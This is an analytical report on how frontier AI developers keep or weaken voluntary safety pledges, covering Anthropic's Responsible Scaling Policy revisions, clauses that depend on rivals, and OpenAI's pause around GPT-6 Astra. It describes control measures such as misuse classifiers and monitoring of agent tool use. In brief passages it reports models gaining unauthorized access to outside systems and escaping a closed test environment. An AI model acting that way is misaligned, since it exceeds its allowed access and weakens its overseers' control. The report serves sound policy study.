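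The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether people at the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could reasonably decline both and still test its models carefully. Since the reviewers chose their own weights, outsiders can't calculate how much these two indicators affected the grades.

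Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release open-weight models. Its customers decide how to adapt the models and can add the controls they need, and Mistral sees open models as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator rewards developers for preventing users from removing safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised at Seoul to do. Meta published one after years of releasing open-weight models.

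The other studies give some reason to think that the Index's ranking does not just reflect the institute's views. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three, including the White House study, which based its questions on the companies' own promises. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three reward companies for publishing a lot, and the Index took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

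The Index may also change what companies do. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and took their growing participation as a sign that they care. As chair, though, he has an interest in presenting the Index as influential. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

### Which promises companies keep

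Companies seem to keep easy, visible promises most often. All 16 White House signatories joined a forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues found only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that shared nonpublic information about their models with the government. Only those two showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list.

This pattern is partly an illusion, because researchers who rely on public evidence will always find more of it for promises that companies carry out in public. The promise to publish reports on models avoids this problem, since a company that publishes nothing has not kept it. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluation results. The promise let companies withhold results that would be dangerous to publish, but that is unlikely to explain why 11 published none.

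It is much harder to tell whether the pledges caused any of this. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and did so once, so their study can't show whether OpenAI would have scored 83 percent without signing. Researchers who studied chemical plants could compare members of the industry's code with nonmembers because the law required both to report their emissions. Researchers could attempt a similar comparison for AI by applying the 30 questions to xAI and Mistral, which did not sign in 2023, and to what the signatories had published before July of that year.

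The Seoul frameworks provide better evidence of an effect, because so many appeared just before or after the deadline. Companies such as Cohere, Naver and G42 had published no framework before they promised one, and all 12 companies with frameworks in the SaferAI study were signatories. Some might have written one anyway to prepare for the European Union's AI Act, but the act does not explain why they published in February 2025, six months before its duties for general-purpose models took effect.

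The frameworks that followed the promise were also thinner. The scores from Stelling and colleagues average about 25 percent for the four companies that had published by July 2024 and 16 percent for the eight that published later. The deadline may not have caused the difference, since the early companies had more time to revise their work and three of them lead the industry. Still, a company that mainly wanted to meet the deadline had little reason to write more than it had to, because nobody could reject a weak framework.

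## How company safety frameworks came to depend on what rivals do

Two of the four companies that weakened a promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI, did so by making their own duties depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's case is better documented because it has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

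### The original promise and its exceptions

The first version matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

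Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much easier to trigger. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also press the US government to act. An ordinary competitor with weaker precautions could trigger this exception, whereas the 2023 version required something close to a malicious actor.

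Version 2.0 also made the policy more flexible in ways unrelated to rivals. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small breaches, such as a round of tests that was three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months and, instead of relying on tests specified in advance, required its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

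### The stronger safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company added classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. It also tightened its security against theft of model weights.

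Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low, not because it knew they had become dangerous. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A precautionary promise should work this way, because a company that waits for proof of danger may get it too late.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. Making them harder to misuse required engineers to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and partners that sold access to the models to run the same protections. A written requirement gave all of them a reason to put this work ahead of other tasks. Karnofsky is an insider and is married to Anthropic's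 president, Daniela Amodei. But he also says he is unsure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more credible.

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month. Until then, the threats ASL-3 covered had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, which invites suspicion.

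Anthropic also takes credit, in its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), for similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "within a few months" of its own. Imitation explains these only in part, since governments were also asking for such policies.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen, because the tests could not reliably show whether a model had reached one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not rule out danger. Laboratory trials gave better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time a trial finished.

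Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, although several began to require safety frameworks by law. The later safety levels looked out of reach for a company acting alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two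 weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold. This did not free Anthropic from all of the work, because it had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its new frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's promise to pause whenever safeguards lag. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded had "not yet arisen".

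The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Anthropic promises to work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models for bad intentions and publish what it finds. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a foreign state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

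Two kinds of document are meant to replace some of the pressure that the pause promise provided. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. The company has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the more dangerous models it uses only internally.

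### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix with three promises about competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What triggers the promise | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
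| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, if necessary, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

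The third promise can apply to today's models, but it leaves out any safeguard that would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor. The other two apply only once a model is highly capable. A model meets that standard if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, for reasons that plausibly include automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

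Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

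Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic said it wants to identify when AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate. But the change makes it harder to trigger the two promises that could require a delay.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them. If they are close, one of the two conditions that trigger the promise about being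 in the lead is already met. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which would be hard to get about OpenAI or Google.

### What Anthropic would have to know

Suppose Anthropic will finish a highly capable model in three months but cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe. One rival already uses a similar model internally, with excellent safeguards. A second rival will have one a month after Anthropic does, and nobody outside that company knows how well it will be protected. Every other developer is more than a year behind.

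Anthropic is not in the lead, because two rivals have such a model or soon will. It also lacks strong evidence that both rivals are careful. It therefore has no duty to delay. If the first rival has a better way of monitoring its AI agents, Anthropic must try to copy it, but can launch its own model in the meantime.

If the second rival proves that its safeguards are strong, Anthropic must hold its model back until its safeguards match those of both rivals. If Anthropic learned that both rivals were a year behind, it would also have to delay, until it could make its own strong argument for safety or lost its lead.

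To know which case it is in, Anthropic needs to find out how capable each rival's unreleased models are, when the next one will be ready, which safeguards it will have and whether they work. It also has to decide what "soon" and "significant lead" mean, since the policy does not define them. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies and will have to use its judgment.

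Even an invited outsider finds such facts hard to establish. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private figures, just short of a doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

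A competitor would know far less than METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and removing the evidence may even be good for safety. But a rival with a promise like Anthropic's would need this kind of evidence to tell whether it had to delay.

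### A different starting point

Anthropic's duties also depended on rivals under version 2, but the starting point changed in 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and has to strengthen them if all the relevant rivals are careful, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund describe this change of baseline, which matters a great deal when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

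Suppose there are four relevant rivals. Each has a 50 percent chance of being visibly careful and a 10 percent chance of being visibly careless. Otherwise, Anthropic can't tell. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the rivals as independent and ignores the promise about being in the lead. Under the old rule, strong safeguards remain in force unless at least one rival is visibly careless. The chance of this is

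0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

Under the new rule, strong safeguards become compulsory only if all four rivals are visibly careful, and the chance is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

The rivals behave the same way in both calculations. The results differ only because of how Anthropic treats the rivals it is unsure about. Better information would narrow the gap, and if Anthropic could always tell whether a rival was careful, the two rules would produce the same result.

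The new policy still commits Anthropic to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and the company did not lower any existing safeguard in February. Version 3.1 also made explicit that the company may pause even when none of the three promises requires it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down alone. But a month later, in November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

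### Whether the old promise was binding

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the old policy as a firm promise to stop. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The employees had presented it as something outsiders could hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances that the company would not speed up the AI race. Other critics said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. They also objected that a promise to pause under certain conditions is not a promise if the company can remove those conditions whenever it likes.

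Karnofsky accepts part of this. He regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral promise, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. But he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of people who made important decisions as a result. He adds that when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, the goals were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never a main goal. METR had proposed from the start that companies could make exceptions if rivals were careless.

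His main defense is that a company should not promise to do something that would be a mistake. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argues that some developers just behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a reason to slow down. He also doubts that any frontier developer would pause substantially because of a policy like this, however it was worded.

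He also concludes from ASL-3 that a target improves a company's conduct if it is difficult but achievable. Staff worked hard to make the models resistant to misuse because they could see how to do it. No one knew how to protect model weights from the best state hackers within two years without nearly stopping development, so that requirement mostly gave people a reason to argue that it did not yet apply.

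This is a good argument against impossible targets, but it does not explain why the replacement for the pause had to be so weak. Karnofsky expects little harm or benefit from the three promises about rivals. He sees them as a signal of intentions, and worries that a stricter version could force Anthropic into an expensive delay that nobody thought wise.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return, which is the choice they prefer.

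They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is high and justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they suggest it could have added unilateral promises that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

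One safeguard in the new policy deserves more credit than its critics give it. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve each Risk Report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve it too. Anthropic must also publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public. These requirements make it harder for the company to lower its standards quietly, though they don't stop a release.

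### The wording at other developers

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

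OpenAI's approach resembles Anthropic's version 2 more than its version 3, because OpenAI starts with the stronger safeguards and needs a reason to relax them. The conditions are stricter in one useful respect, since OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the careless company's. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

The table compares five frameworks. Companies revise these texts often, so the dates matter.

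| Developer | Version | What part rivals play |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It must reach the highest standard only if it leads or its rivals are careful |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own recommended measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
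| Meta | February 2025 | A model crosses a threshold only if it would make a catastrophe possible in a way that nothing else does |
| xAI | August 2025 | Its main limit on weapons-related answers is a fixed test score that does not depend on rivals |

Google DeepMind's wording gives the company the most freedom, because it does not specify how many others must act or what they must do. Under Meta's wording, a model may not cross the threshold at all if a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help, because Meta's model then adds nothing unique. Meta would not have to invoke an exception, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's release had changed Meta's decision.

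xAI's limit is easier to check. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. A fixed score doesn't weaken when a competitor is careless, but it is only as good as the questions, and xAI can change it.

### Whether one careless company releases the rest

These clauses make sense if developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers to show restraint as long as the others do. A company then has a reason to keep its safeguards if dropping them would allow its rivals to drop theirs.

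The starting point also matters. If every developer began with strong safeguards and used OpenAI's wording, none would have grounds to relax first. But none would have to improve first if they all began with weak safeguards and made Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals. Anthropic's promise about being in the lead partly solves this problem, because a company that is clearly ahead must act without waiting for the others. It doesn't help when two or three developers are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to race.

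A single careless company can give OpenAI grounds to relax and can prevent Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals from ever taking effect. Each careful company might then reason that relaxing would add little to the danger that already exists. In the earlier example of five careful developers at 0.5 percent each and a careless sixth at 6 percent, the combined risk was 8.3 percent if the risks were independent. If one of the five relaxes and its risk rises to 2 percent, the total becomes 9.7 percent. If all five do so, it reaches 15 percent.

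OpenAI's conditions would not necessarily prevent this, because each of the five would still be three times as safe as the sixth. A better test would be whether the risk would stay acceptable if every developer in the same position relaxed by the same amount.

Conditional promises would also work better if developers could learn about one another's safety measures without giving away secrets. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic found a convincing way to rule out catastrophe from models with bad goals, it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately with the companies concerned. An evaluator with access to several developers could also tell each of them whether the others met an agreed standard, without revealing how they met it. Anthropic would then be unsure about fewer rivals and less able to use that uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

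## Cases in which a pledge did or did not change a developer's conduct

Developers evade or break pledges in four main ways. Some delay, doing what they promised after the date they gave. Some read the promise narrowly, so that the case at hand falls outside it. Some leave the promise standing but don't do what they promised. Others withdraw it openly, as Google did in February 2025 with its weapons pledge and Anthropic did a year later with its promise to pause. Open withdrawals are the easiest to prove, because the company dates and explains them itself. The other forms usually lead to an argument about what the company had promised.

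A company that kept a promise might have acted the same way without it. The cases below therefore raise two separate questions: whether the company did what it promised, and whether the promise was the reason.

### The computing power promised for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute, or computing power, comes mostly from specialized chips, and research teams inside AI companies compete for it.

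The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his colleagues had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Within days Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to check Fortune's report. Its reputation suffered somewhat, but it faced no formal penalty.

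OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not of what it would acquire later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, it could have kept its promise with 20 units, or 2 percent of the total. The wording also left open whether the team should get an equal amount each year, so OpenAI could have defended a slow start. That defense became much weaker when it dissolved the team after ten months. OpenAI could still claim that similar research elsewhere in the company counted toward the promise, and outsiders could not check that claim.

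The team may have received more chips than it would have without the promise. OpenAI's internal records could support this if they show that alignment research got a larger share of the chips after July 2023, or that managers cited the promise when they granted a request.

### xAI's late framework

xAI promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft that month, which consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises. In the draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months. It let that date pass without a public explanation and published a more complete framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

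Nobody penalized xAI for the delay. METR had included the draft in its count of 12 frameworks, so a company could get onto the list with a document it admitted was unfinished.

The Seoul pledge probably explains xAI's draft, which appeared just in time for the summit. It explains the full version less well, because xAI finished that in August 2025, the month the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect, and the company had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Dated intermediate drafts would show whether xAI had worked steadily since February or had started again as the law approached.

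### Which releases trigger a promise

Most promises to test or report apply to a "new", "significant" or "frontier" model, and the developer usually decides whether a release fits the description. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when reporters asked for its missing safety report. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, although it said the model outperformed some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

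OpenAI had a reasonable case, since it already had more capable reasoning models and its promise to the White House required reports only on significant models within a limited scope. But OpenAI also decides which models are covered. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company updated the day after the launch, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

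In February 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use of a model with that rating. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

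The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the danger mentions long-range autonomy. But the requirement itself contains no such condition, and two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Their view is more convincing, because if OpenAI's reading were right, the company's inability to measure autonomy would excuse it from a safeguard meant for autonomous models.

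Google faced a similar complaint that month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The company later added that further tests had shown the update was safe enough to release.

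Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading, but Google may still have kept its promise, because it had promised to evaluate the update and says it did. The dates and results of those tests would show whether it kept the promise. Neither company faced any consequence beyond criticism.

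### What Britain was promised after Bletchley

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley summit that November, he announced an agreement under which governments would help test new models before and after release. The published record of that agreement was a statement by the chair, which included no list of models, no dates and no minimum period for testing. The June wording was also ambiguous, because a government can have "priority" access to a model that is already on sale.

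Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. The government could not compel the companies to give access, and the main consequence for them was the embarrassment caused by the article.

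Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of that model and of OpenAI's o1. But Google gave the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

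By July 2026 the institute was testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The day after GPT-6 Astra was released, Patience (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the institute had tested that model too. The timing suggests the institute had early access but doesn't establish when the tests began. Access still depends on each developer's agreement.

The Bletchley promise may have gradually led to the improvement by giving officials something to cite. But by then the institute had also hired skilled testers whose findings were useful to the companies, which could explain the improvement even without the promise. Correspondence showing when each company offered access, and what reason it gave, would help separate these explanations.

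### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The most important case of a pledge possibly holding a developer back is GPT-6 Astra. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reported that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run because cybersecurity researchers had rated Astra "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

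OpenAI described the events in three posts: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Together with the safety report it published at launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they give this sequence:

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
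| After the Hugging Face attack | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
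| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI did pause, but Voss's account merges several events. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. According to the system card, the concern about Astra came "soon after" the first new controls. OpenAI cited the attack, the concern about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for slowing down. It restarted the largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place, four days before it publicly confirmed the rating. OpenAI set that rating itself, based on its tests and expert assessments.

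Voss also reports that some business customers lost access mid-task. OpenAI's accounts of August mention only research and training. Since Astra's release, however, its monitoring system has been able to stop a customer's task, which may have caused the confusion.

### Whether OpenAI did what its framework required

Read literally, the framework is stricter than OpenAI's conduct. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after its warning about Astra, the company was still promising a revision.

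OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed its new controls. It can argue that the duty to halt did not yet apply, because that duty covers a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. The duty also ends once the company has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it did this by announcing its new controls.

On a stricter reading, the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had spent the preceding weeks defining its security requirements and starting to put them in place, so the controls of 7 August were not yet a finished standard. To judge whether OpenAI met the requirement, an outsider would need to know which work on Astra continued between those dates and how well OpenAI had protected it.

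### Whether the framework caused the slowdown

OpenAI would probably have paused its training for two weeks even without a framework. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and it needed to prevent a repeat. It also had to consider whether staff would leave. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

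The framework contributed more to the restrictions on Astra itself. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced the restrictions the next day. Its staff could act that quickly partly because they had agreed years earlier on what would count as too dangerous. They also had to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

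Anthropic is a rough comparison because its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but it no longer had a firm promise to pause. On 14 August it maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. This difference is consistent with the idea that OpenAI's written threshold influenced its conduct. But OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment, whereas Anthropic's had internet access because of a mistake, so the companies might have responded differently regardless of their promises.

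Better evidence would come from Astra's schedule as planned before 6 August and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group. If managers had wanted to continue and the group had stopped them by citing the framework, the pledge would clearly have changed what OpenAI did. If everyone already wanted to slow down, OpenAI may only have used the framework's terms to describe a decision it would have made anyway.

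### Other models held back or restricted

OpenAI also restricted Astra after releasing it, at first letting only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with a program for defenders to follow. This matches the framework, which lets OpenAI rely on limiting access to people it trusts. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the release still drew an accusation that OpenAI had broken California law by not publishing promised risk assessments.

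On 28 September 2026 CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Giving up a release is costly, so this is good evidence that safety concerns affected what OpenAI did. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's published framework did, because "the bar" could also mean an unpublished standard. A record of which test the model failed, and of whether OpenAI had set the passing score beforehand, would show which standard OpenAI applied.

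An earlier delay was more clearly connected to the framework's subject, but not to its text. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model in years, the second postponement in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* attributes the delay to extra safety tests. Samaa TV quotes Aidan Clark, who oversaw the model, as writing that his team wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which covers more than safety. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a strong open model, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to take more time.

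The framework probably affected how OpenAI tested the model, though not necessarily how long it waited to release it. When OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the framework calls for evaluators to consider fine-tuning (further training), because an attacker could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it, concluded that even this copy did not reach the High level, and released the model in August 2025.

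Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 are the best-documented case of a framework changing a product, because Holden Karnofsky has described their effect from inside the company. No comparable account exists of OpenAI's decisions.

### Why breach and compliance are both hard to prove

OpenAI's central promise is that it will not release a dangerous model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, and OpenAI had other layers of protection. But the framework gives no figure that these safeguards had to reach, so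 neither OpenAI nor its critics can prove whether they were sufficient, even if OpenAI did everything a careful company would do.

A company that wants credit for restraint therefore gains little from vague wording. If OpenAI had published its Critical standard before August 2026, it could have shown that the Astra work it continued met that standard. Instead it had to ask the public to trust its judgment, which a company that had cut corners would also have done.

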